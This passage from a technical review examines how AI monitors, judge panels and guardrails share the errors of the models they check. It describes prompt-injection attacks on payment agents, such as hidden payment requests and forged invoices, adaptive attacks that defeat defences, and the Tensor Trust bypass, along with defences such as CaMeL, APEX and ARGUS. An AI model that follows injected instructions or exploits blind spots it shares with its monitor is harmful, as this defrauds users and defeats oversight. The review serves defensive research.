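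Gorbett and colleagues use the term "false agreement" for cases where both models accept the same false claim, and they measure it as a share of all false claims. This is the same quantity as the coincident-failure rate, so the same formula applies.

The comparison of model families used two kinds of probe, which read a model's activations while it processes a claim. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. A logistic probe uses the boundary that best separates the two groups.

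| Probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a checker from another model family lowered the correlation with both probes. However, it lowered false agreement by only about one percentage point with the mass-mean probe and not at all with the logistic probe.

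The comparison is slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probe, it was still lower for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%), but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

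The gain is small because about half of false agreement happens by chance and would remain even if the checker's errors were completely independent. In the fairer comparison with the mass-mean probe, chance accounted for about 5 percentage points of false agreement, whether or not the families matched. Correlation added 4.9 points within families and 3.8 across them.

Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn much more by measuring a few candidate pairs than by choosing a model from a different brand.

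### When a more correlated checker is better

Minimising correlation can lead a developer to choose the worse checker. Suppose the monitored model accepts 20% of false claims, and the developer has two possible checkers. The first also accepts 20%, with a ρ of 0.2. The second accepts only 8%, but with a ρ of 0.4. By the formula, 7.2% of false claims get past both the model and the first checker, compared with 5.9% for the model and the second. Coverage is therefore 64% with the first checker and 70% with the second.

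Gorbett and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. The models said yes too readily, which inflated false agreement to 30.2%. To make the comparison fair, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the answers and the mass-mean probes accepted the same number of claims:

| | ρ | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
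|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 0.25 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 0.28 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. False agreement fell by almost a third because each probe made fewer mistakes. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

The comparison favours the probes, because researchers trained them on labelled claims, while the models answered without any extra training. The researchers also turned off written reasoning in the models that have it, so an ordinary checker that reasons before answering might do better than the models in the table. All the claims came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written.

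A developer can't always find a checker more accurate than the model being checked, especially when that model is one of the best available. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. So a weak checker raises false alarms as well as missing errors. A stronger checker reduces both problems, but if more accurate models also share more errors, the gain will be smaller than the difference in accuracy suggests.

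### Monitors that read the watched model's activations

The probes in that experiment read the activations of the models doing the checking. A probe can also read the activations of the model it monitors, as some of Anthropic's monitors for its Claude models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company considers such monitoring more urgent than before because more of a model's reasoning now takes place internally, where a monitor that reads only text can't detect it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

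Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor that reads a model's activations doesn't rely on what the model writes, but it still depends on the model for everything it reads. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's only backups. If the agent has inferred that the company needs them, its activations may contain evidence of this even when its written reasoning doesn't. If it has misclassified them as duplicates, its activations will reflect the same error, and a probe trained to detect deception will have no deception to detect. A second model that checks the files for itself might notice the error.

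### Testing with opposite claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that can reveal some of it without that knowledge, by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, one pair consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

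Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim on 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. On 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The test detects these 6 contradictions, which shows that the rate is at least 6%. On the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

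The test therefore misses errors that come from a consistent misconception shared by both models. If both accept the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains and reject the claim that people use more, their answers contain no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic can raise the lower limit without labels or further assumptions, because the models' answers would be the same whichever claim were true.

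Across four datasets, and after correction for the tendency to say yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement among the models' answers. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, even if it shares many errors with another model, so training models to pass the test would make it less useful. The test also needs well-formed pairs, because accepting both claims is not an error if both are true.

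The probes' own uncertainty helps a developer a little in choosing which claims to recheck. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and picked the 10% where at least one probe was closest to rejecting the claim. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. They also trained a classifier to find false agreements directly. It worked well on the type of data it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.82 for mass-mean probes, but this fell to about 0.64 on new datasets. The classifier did no better with both models' activations than with those of the better model alone.

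### Panels of judges

Some developers have a panel of judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

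The average ρ between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where k is the size of the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

With the same ρ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual error patterns but uncorrelated errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer needs labelled data to find out which member is best.

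Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99 votes.

Using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors here too. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (ρ = 0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average ρ to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

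A panel can be more useful if a person reviews every case on which the judges disagree. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. The majority was wrong on 280 pairs, so a person who reviewed every divided vote would see about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to read 681 pairs.

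### Errors that every model makes

Panels with the same average correlation between pairs can also differ in how often all their members fail together, as Chen proves for any group of three or more. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three get question 1 wrong, and each also misses a different one of the remaining questions. In the second case, each pair of models shares one wrong answer, and all three get question 4 right. In both cases every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one, so every ρ is zero. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

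Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but no panel of these models would have included one that solved any of them.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because in a large group at least one model usually guesses correctly. Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions, both as multiple choice and with written answers. At least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form, but all of them failed 10 of the 79 when they had to write their own answers. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so shared errors among the graders could have affected that count.

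Chen's results also support mixing models when they are about equally good. Three different models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a ρ of 0.42, did 2.7 percentage points better on average than three attempts by the best model, whose errors had a ρ of 0.80. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. On a hard benchmark, groups of three were on average 10 points less accurate than their best member.

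Many judges give a score instead of a vote, and developers average the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average error for J judges is

variance of c + (variance of u) / J

If c has a variance of 1 and u has a variance of 4, a single judge's error has a variance of 5. Averaging five judges reduces this to 1.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but no number of judges can reduce it below 1. How much the judges disagree depends only on u, so they can agree closely while all making the same mistake.

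If every judge scores long answers two points too high, the scores will be the same as if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

Shared errors do more harm when a developer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because the judges may have overrated that answer. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so it is about 2.2 times as high for 32 answers as for 2.

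They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, using 32 answers to each problem written by a small, weak model. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge. But the panel still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel. For these problems, a program could compare each final answer with the known solution. Another language model would be a less convincing check because it might overrate the same answers as the judges.

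## Guardrails that read the same context as the agent

When an AI agent and its guardrail tend to make the same errors, someone can deliberately cause those errors in both. The agent reads text from strangers as part of its work, and one of them can write a passage that misleads both the agent and the guardrail.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay their latest electricity bill. By the time the agent makes the payment, its context contains the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request, a list of emails, the bill and a record of its earlier steps. Developers can put markers around the bill to show that it comes from outside, but *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that markers are not a complete security boundary, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text through the same mechanism.

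Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places an instruction in an email, a web page or a database record, and the agent treats it as if it came from the user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1,054-case test by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time.

If a guardrail reads the same context as the agent, prompt injection becomes a common cause of failure. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that a detector forces the attacker to deceive both the detector and the agent. This is harder than deceiving the agent alone, but a single passage can deceive both. A low error correlation is also less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 20% of an attacker's emails mislead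 the agent, 5% mislead the guardrail, and the two failures are independent. Only 1% of emails get past both, but if the attacker sends 200 different emails, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

### Obeying a text and believing it

A passage can mislead a model by giving it instructions or false information. If an agent is asked to pay a bill that contains a hidden request for a second payment, it may follow that request. If the bill lists a thief's account number, the agent can do exactly what the user asked and still pay the thief. A guardrail that reads the same bill may likewise follow a passage addressed to it, or accept the account number and judge the payment harmless.

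*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) measured the two failures separately on 7,488 tasks planned by GPT-5.4, of which 4,805 were unsafe. Safety instructions in the prompt, with no other defence, let through 51% of the unsafe actions that came from injected commands and 86% of those that came from false beliefs. A defence that looks for commands cannot detect a false statement that contains none.

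They also had GPT-5.4 judge proposed actions on 500 tasks, and it let through 99% of the unsafe ones. The best of four improved versions, which deliberated over several turns, still let through 79%, and only 71% of legitimate tasks succeeded. The planner and the judge were the same model, so the test can't separate the effect of shared text from the effect of shared weights. The result depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. When Zhang and colleagues set up GPT-5.4 to keep outside instructions from taking effect, it stopped all 40 unsafe actions in a standard set but let through 7 of 30 in a set designed to exploit its trust.

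### What a guardrail can read

A guardrail that reads the whole context has the most information. It can detect that the user asked for one payment, that the email contains a request for two, and that the agent is about to make the second. But it also reads everything that misled the agent, as well as the agent's own explanation of why the payment is reasonable, so it can be misled in the same ways.

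A guardrail that reads only the untrusted text doesn't inherit mistakes from the agent's reasoning. If it is a classifier that outputs a score and has no tools, an instruction to send money can't make it send any. It can still misclassify a passage written to look ordinary. Without the user's request, it also can't determine which instructions are legitimate. For example, if the user has asked the agent to do what Alice wants, an instruction in Alice's email is to be expected.

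A third option is for the guardrail to read only the user's request and the proposed action. A guardrail that never reads the email can't follow instructions in it, unless the attacker's words also appear in the action, for example in the message attached to a payment. It can easily reject a payment when the user asked for a summary, but it can't judge details the user left open. The request to pay the latest bill doesn't give an amount or account number, so the guardrail can't tell a payment to a thief from a payment to the electricity company.

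A guardrail can read a record of where each value in a payment came from, such as an amount taken from a bill and an account number taken from the user's saved payees. If ordinary software writes this record as the data arrive, nothing in an email can alter it. The guardrail can then block a payment to any account number that came from an email, however convincing the email is. But it can't judge whether a source is truthful, so it also blocks payments to legitimate account numbers that came from emails.

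Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, compared these kinds of defences on AgentLure, a benchmark they built. It has 40 tasks in which the agent must read something before it can know what to do. Each task comes with eight types of attack, for a total of 320 attack cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Defence | Main basis for its decision | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
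|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| InjecGuard | Untrusted text | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| ToolFilter | User's request and the proposed tool | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| ACE | Plan made from the user's request | 11.6% | 80.0% |
| ARGUS | Evidence behind each value | 3.8% | 87.5% |

ToolFilter makes a list of permitted tools from the user's request. If the user asks to pay a bill, the list has to include the payment tool, which can also be used to pay the attacker. Putting markers around the untrusted text didn't help, and 34.7% of attacks succeeded.

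ARGUS is Weng and colleagues' own design. It is substantially more secure than InjecGuard, allowing about 12 successful attacks compared with 41. The difference in usefulness is negligible, because one task out of 40 is 2.5 percentage points.

### One bill through four designs

Other designs control where untrusted text can go. Suppose the email contains a bill for £90 and a hidden request to send £1,000 to another account.

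Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Here the plan would be to find the latest bill, read it and make one payment. The software runs only those steps, so the hidden request can't add a second payment. But the model fills in the amount and account number after reading the email, so an injected passage can still make it enter the attacker's account number.

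In the dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools without reading the email, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number, and ordinary software stores them under names such as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT. The privileged model requests a payment using only those names, and the software substitutes the values when it makes the payment. The software can also reject any amount that isn't a number, so that field can't contain an instruction. The quarantined model can still return the wrong account number.

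*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a looser separation, in which the agent that reads untrusted text sends bounded hints to the agent that acts. The acting agent gets more information, but its safety then depends on how tightly the hints are limited.

In **CaMeL** (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and checks a policy before every tool call. For example, a policy could allow payments only to accounts on the user's own list of payees. If the account number came from the email, its tag shows this and the interpreter refuses the payment. As with the signature on a LiDAR point in Certified Control, the untrusted component can't forge the tag. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes a related approach, in which untrusted text may influence the code an agent writes, but the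 code must pass a type check before it runs.

**Checks at the point of action.** *APEX* (2026) lets the agent read the email and choose its own steps. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the allowed sources of each value in them. For the bill, the contract might allow one payment, with the amount and account number taken from the latest bill.

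When the agent proposes a payment, APEX works backwards through the contract to find which values it needs, gets them from a log of tool results, and rejects the payment if it doesn't match them. Scripts list the values the contract allows, and a language model chooses among them if several fit. The £1,000 payment matches nothing in the contract, so APEX rejects it.

APEX also plants decoys. It might replace the account number in the hidden request with a unique made-up string. The agent never needs that string to pay the bill correctly, so if it appears in a proposed payment, the agent must have used information the task didn't call for.

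None of this helps if the attacker changes the account number on the bill and the contract takes the number from the bill, because APEX will then find that the payment matches.

### Results for these designs

*APEX* compares its system with CaMeL and others on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the agent. AgentDojo simulates settings such as banking and injects instructions into what the agent reads. The part of ASB used here also adds tools that belong to the attacker.

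| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed when not attacked | ASB: attacks that succeeded | ASB: tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 88.7% | 59.8% | 88.2% |
| Spotlighting | 0.2% | 94.8% | 51.1% | 92.2% |
| TaskShield | 0.3% | 43.3% | 14.5% | 78.4% |
| CaMeL | 1.1% | 76.3% | 13.8% | 88.2% |
| APEX | 0% | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% |

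Spotlighting only marks the untrusted text and adds an instruction not to obey it. It stopped almost every attack on AgentDojo but hardly any on ASB, so a near-zero attack success rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of security. TaskShield, which checks whether actions fit the user's task, blocked most attacks but also stopped the agent from completing half of its ordinary tasks on AgentDojo.

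CaMeL's 13.8% on ASB is surprising for a design meant to keep untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. It isn't clear whether the design itself or the way the researchers adapted it to this benchmark is responsible. They were testing a competitor to their own system, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

They also tried attacks that adapt to the defence in use. On a subset of ASB, the success rate rose from 10.8% to 26.3% against CaMeL and from 41% to 86% against an undefended agent. It stayed at zero against APEX, but that result may not last. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

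The contract provided most of the protection on ASB. Without it, 57.6% of attacks succeeded, almost as many as with no defence, whereas removing the decoys changed nothing. The decoys did matter on MCPTox, a benchmark in which attackers tamper with tools and their descriptions, where removing them let 6.5% of attacks succeed.

### When the agent has to act on what it reads

A contract fixed in advance can't fully cover a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the user is relying on the email to specify the actions. A guardrail that treats the email purely as data leaves the agent with nothing to do, but one that accepts the email as a source of instructions lets an attacker add their own.

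ARGUS is meant for such tasks. It keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions, and it checks every action that would change something outside the agent:

1. As each text arrives, ARGUS divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or relies on a claim that nothing earlier supports.
2. When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS traces each value in it back to the passages that support it.
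3. If any of these passages is anomalous, ARGUS tests whether the benign passages alone would justify the value.
4. It also compares the action with limits that it took from the user's request at the start.

In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, a note on a bill contained a request for an additional payment as a service charge. Nothing else the agent had read supported the charge, so ARGUS labelled the note anomalous and blocked the payment.

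ARGUS is less separate from the agent than this procedure suggests. Its labelling and tracing use the same model as the agent, GPT-4o-mini, and read the same email. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling step, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the 28.8% for an undefended agent. Most of the protection therefore comes from one language model's reading of the attacker's text. That model does better than a general safety judge might, probably because it answers a narrower question and can compare the text with a record of earlier evidence.

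Weng and colleagues also gave attackers full details of the defence and let them rewrite their attacks, which raised the success rate to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from messages passed between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. These messages normally report what somebody else wants, so a false one is hard to tell from a true one. The final test used only one rewrite per case, and a persistent attacker would try many.

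An agent can also fail to complete the user's task even when the guardrail stops the attack. With ARGUS, the agent completed the user's task in 34.1% of attacked cases, compared with 38.4% without any defence.

One of the rewritten attacks that succeeded was a forged invoice. It contained no suspicious instruction, and the attacker's account was the only one mentioned anywhere. The evidence, though false, justified every step from the user's request to the payment.

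### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol proposes a definition that makes it easier to state what isolation can achieve. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model reads untrusted text as data and never obeys it.

The definition concerns leaks of private data. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same text, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker can observe a difference between the runs. The real agent has relative security if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak involving the same secrets, though the attacker's text may be different.

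Suppose an assistant's plan is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and it obeys. Dongol's definition allows this, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that violates the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

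Dongol proves that a simple monitor called a fence always provides relative security. The fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives them back. The proof holds for any plan, however well or poorly the model resists attacks, but it assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows the instruction.

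The monitor can make the agent much less useful. If it blocks the payment tool, the agent can't pay a bill after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't pay either. Even a monitor that blocks everything would satisfy relative security.

The dual-model pattern has mixed results under this definition. Without tags on the data, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends out. With tags like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks this, but in Dongol's example it also blocks the honest reply. Tags can also miss a subtler leak, where the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Each number is harmless by itself, but the choice between them can reveal something private. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol has not yet analysed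 that mode.

An attack can do damage without leaking anything, as the £1,000 payment would. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, therefore adds a second definition, relative integrity. Roughly, if untrusted text can change what the agent does, the result must be something that the reference agent could also have done, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. Dongol applies it to an agent that has to pay an invoice received by email and obeys whatever the invoice contains:

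| Invoice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accepted | The reference agent makes the same payment |
| With an instruction to change the payee to the attacker | Accepted | The reference agent would pay the attacker if the payee field named them |
| With an instruction to make an extra payment | Rejected | No invoice makes the reference agent pay twice |
| With an instruction to delete the email afterwards | Rejected | The reference agent never deletes anything in this task |

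The second verdict shows where isolation stops helping. If an agent passes, an attacker can do no more through it than they could by writing a false invoice. To stop false invoices, a designer has to change the plan or the monitor. In a model of an AgentDojo banking task, Dongol replaces the fence with a list of the user's known billers. The agent can then pay a genuine bill, and no injected text can send money to anyone off the list. Injected text could still cause a second payment to a company on the list.

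Relative security and relative integrity can both accept a check that is plainly broken. In the online game Tensor Trust, players guard accounts with a prompt that contains a secret code, and a language model decides whether a visitor has entered it. One short input that was not the code got into 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes. Dongol replayed the recorded answers with a private record placed behind each account. Relative security accepts the result because, for any two codes, a visitor to the reference agent could enter one of them and learn whether it was right. Relative integrity accepts it because a visitor with the correct code would have received the same record. A stricter property, relative robustness, rejects the check because it requires the same runs of the reference agent to match both the leak and the action.

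Dongol selected these 43 accounts because the attack worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The fix is to have ordinary software compare the input with the code. More generally, a model can extract a value from untrusted text, but it's safer to have ordinary software make the decision about that value, because persuasive wording in the text doesn't affect it.

These definitions require a plan that is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Many agents choose each step based on the last one, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

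### Evidence from outside the document

To catch a false value, a monitor must check it against something the attacker didn't write. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks with the issuer and comparisons with other records. For the electricity bill, software could compare the account number with the one the user paid last quarter.

Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind for agents that use web pages. A language model may propose an action, but its statements don't count as evidence that the action is safe. Separate programs must confirm each fact that matters, such as whether a button exists or whether a recipient is trusted. They read the page's code, the text visible in a screenshot, and the accessibility tree (a description of the page that screen readers use). In a test with 200 generated tasks, none of the 140 unsafe actions got through, and all 60 legitimate tasks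 succeeded. When the programs used only one of these three sources, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through.

Multiplying the three sources' error rates is risky, as it is with a car's camera, radar and LiDAR, because the sources can fail together. Whoever controls the web page can influence all three at once. A coordinated attack succeeded in all 100 trials before Zhang and colleagues strengthened the individual programs, and in none of 300 trials afterwards. Their system also relies on information kept outside the page, such as the user's instruction, the browser's record of where the page came from and a list of approved sites. A forger can make the email, the attached bill and the linked payment page show the same account number, but can't change which account the user paid last quarter.

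## How to test whether a separation is real

Zhang and colleagues attacked their three sources at once and found that all three could fail together. Engineers can test a car or a robot similarly, by breaking whatever the monitored system and its monitor share and recording what each does.

### The procedure

1. Trace every input of both components back to the sensor that measured it or the person who wrote it, and list the sources that both depend on.
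2. Inject a fault at each common source while a real danger is present, such as a dummy in the vehicle's path.
3. Record whether each component responds correctly, and count the trials in which both fail.
4. Repeat the tests after every change to either component.

The trace has to include signals that can switch the monitor off or change its limits. On Air France 447, the stall warning had its own sensors, but low airspeed readings could silence it. The trace must also include what went into building the two components, such as requirements, training images and labelling rules, which don't appear on a wiring diagram. It isn't always obvious whether two things are linked. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses expert knowledge and additional experiments to decide which variables depend directly on each other.

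A tester can easily inject a fault in the wrong place and miss a shared input. If the tester freezes the camera image inside the driving software, the monitor still receives live images, detects a test dummy and brakes, so the two components look separate. If the tester freezes the image at the camera, before the data splits, both components get the old image and neither reacts.

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit for cars has 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. It inserts faults in bursts of consecutive frames and labels every faulty frame, so a tester can compare each component's output before, during and after the fault.

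Testers can check the effect of a shared list of object classes by presenting something the list omits. People who didn't write the list should choose the test cases, for example from accident records or operators' reports. For an AI agent and its guardrail, a tester can plant a misleading passage in a document before either reads it, or ask for a harmful action that fits none of the guardrail's categories.

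Each trial has one of four outcomes: both components respond correctly, only the monitored system fails, only the monitor fails, or both fail. A tester can use these counts to calculate each component's failure rate, ρ, and coverage. Some trials should have no injected fault, to check whether the monitor would have missed the dummy anyway.

These counts treat all failures as equally serious. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that account for severity. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and it can be negative if needless interventions are dangerous. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains compared with perfect perception, and availability cost is the useful work lost to interventions. Guerin and colleagues warn that a result holds only for the perception model and conditions tested.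 Retraining that model can by itself lower the monitor's coverage, so the fourth step applies even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Fault injection shows what happens when a common source fails, but not how often it fails. The overall risk needs both:

rate of coincident failures = sum over all common sources of (how often the source fails) × (share of those occasions on which both components fail)

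The first factor has to come from maintenance records or long operation. The sum also leaves out any source that the trace missed.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a way to keep track of the results. Their templates for safety arguments, which include one for monitors and one for later changes to the system, record every reason to doubt a claim as a "defeater". Some defeaters weaken the support for a claim, as an untested shared camera does for the claim that a monitor is independent. Others are reasons to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the monitor and the system fail together.

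### What standards ask about shared sources

ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, requires a search for common causes. The current edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision, has a clause on analysing dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them. According to exida, the 2011 edition defines dependent failures statistically, but the analysis consists mostly of looking for causes.

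Engineers usually test a separation with a checklist. One example, for dependent failure analysis (DFA), is *DFA failure initiators* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software. Under shared information inputs, it lists configuration data, global variables, hardware readings that pass to two functions, and messages that one function sends to several others. An engineer who worked through this list would notice if a monitor used the driving software's camera or its list of obstacles.

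The checklist is weaker on specifications. It covers whether the two parts share developers, tools or even a social and cultural context, but only if the design requires diverse software. It has no entry for shared requirements, training data or hazard lists, and it would cover object classes only if the developers had stored them as configuration data. Under the checklist, a message is trustworthy if it arrives uncorrupted, on time and at the right address, so a list of obstacles that omits a pedestrian can pass. Every entry is rated "medium" importance, so the checklist doesn't help an engineer decide what to test first.

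Part 9 also excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing in it is broken. Possenti and colleagues therefore place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and weather and glare under ISO 21448. A team that did only the ISO 26262 analysis might never check whether low sun blinds both components.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives shared specifications more prominence. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the staff who review digital control systems for nuclear plants. It lists three conditions that can make redundant parts fail together:

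- identical requirements or designs
- identical copies of software
- unidentified dependencies or unintended interactions, especially if the systems share resources such as networks, controllers or power supplies

The NRC holds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are. Its reviewers instead look at how the plant would cope if one happened, a form of fault injection on paper. They consider both needless activations and failures to act. The NRC also warns in its guidance that a published method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. The same caution seems right for the checklist scores behind many beta factors. In a report for the NRC, Liu and Ma (2026) still describe common-cause failures and reliability estimates for digital controls as a challenge.

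### Why low correlation is hard to prove

An engineer might try to avoid this investigation by measuring ρ and showing that it is small. Gottschalk and colleagues derive how much data that would take.

Let q be the highest acceptable probability that the whole system fails on any one occasion. A tester who observes no failures in N occasions can be 95% confident that the probability is below q if (1 − q)^N is at most 0.05. For small q, this means

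N ≈ 3/q

If q is one in 100 million, the direct test takes about 300 million occasions.

Suppose the system has two equally reliable components and fails only when both do. If they are independent, each can be allowed to fail with probability p = √q, or one in 10,000. Testing each component to that level takes only about 37,000 occasions, allowing for the chance of error in either test.

If the components are not independent, the formula for coincident failures gives, for small p,

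P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp

If ρ is no larger than p, the correlation at most doubles the risk. The tester therefore has to show that ρ is at most √q, which is 0.0001 in this example.

Even if the true ρ is exactly zero, an estimate from N occasions will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. About 95% of estimates will lie within 1.96/√N of zero. To conclude that ρ is no larger than √q, the tester needs 1.96/√N ≤ √q, which gives

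N ≥ 3.84/q

This comes to 384 million occasions, slightly more than the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues give 2.7 instead of 3.84 because they use the value for a one-sided interval in a two-sided formula. With either number, proving a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

Redundancy can't reduce the amount of testing needed, because the evidence about a small ρ comes from coincident failures, the same events that the direct test has to wait for. If the components are independent, 384 million occasions will produce only about four coincident failures. Gottschalk and colleagues also doubt that a low correlation would stay low as places and conditions change, so the tester might have to start again.

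### What a small test can show

Rejecting independence can take far less data. If both components fail fairly often, an estimate of ρ above 1.96/√N rejects independence at the 95% confidence level. That threshold is about 0.2 for 100 occasions and about 0.02 for 10,000. The pairs of networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained had correlations well above 0.5 on test sets of 10,000 photographs and about 65,600 letters, so their tests easily rejected independence. They also rejected it among the images on which the networks were least confident.

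When failures are rare, one joint failure may be enough evidence that two components don't fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 occasions and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in 100 million occasions. The chance of a joint failure within the first 10,000 occasions would be about one in 10,000, so a common cause would be a much better explanation.

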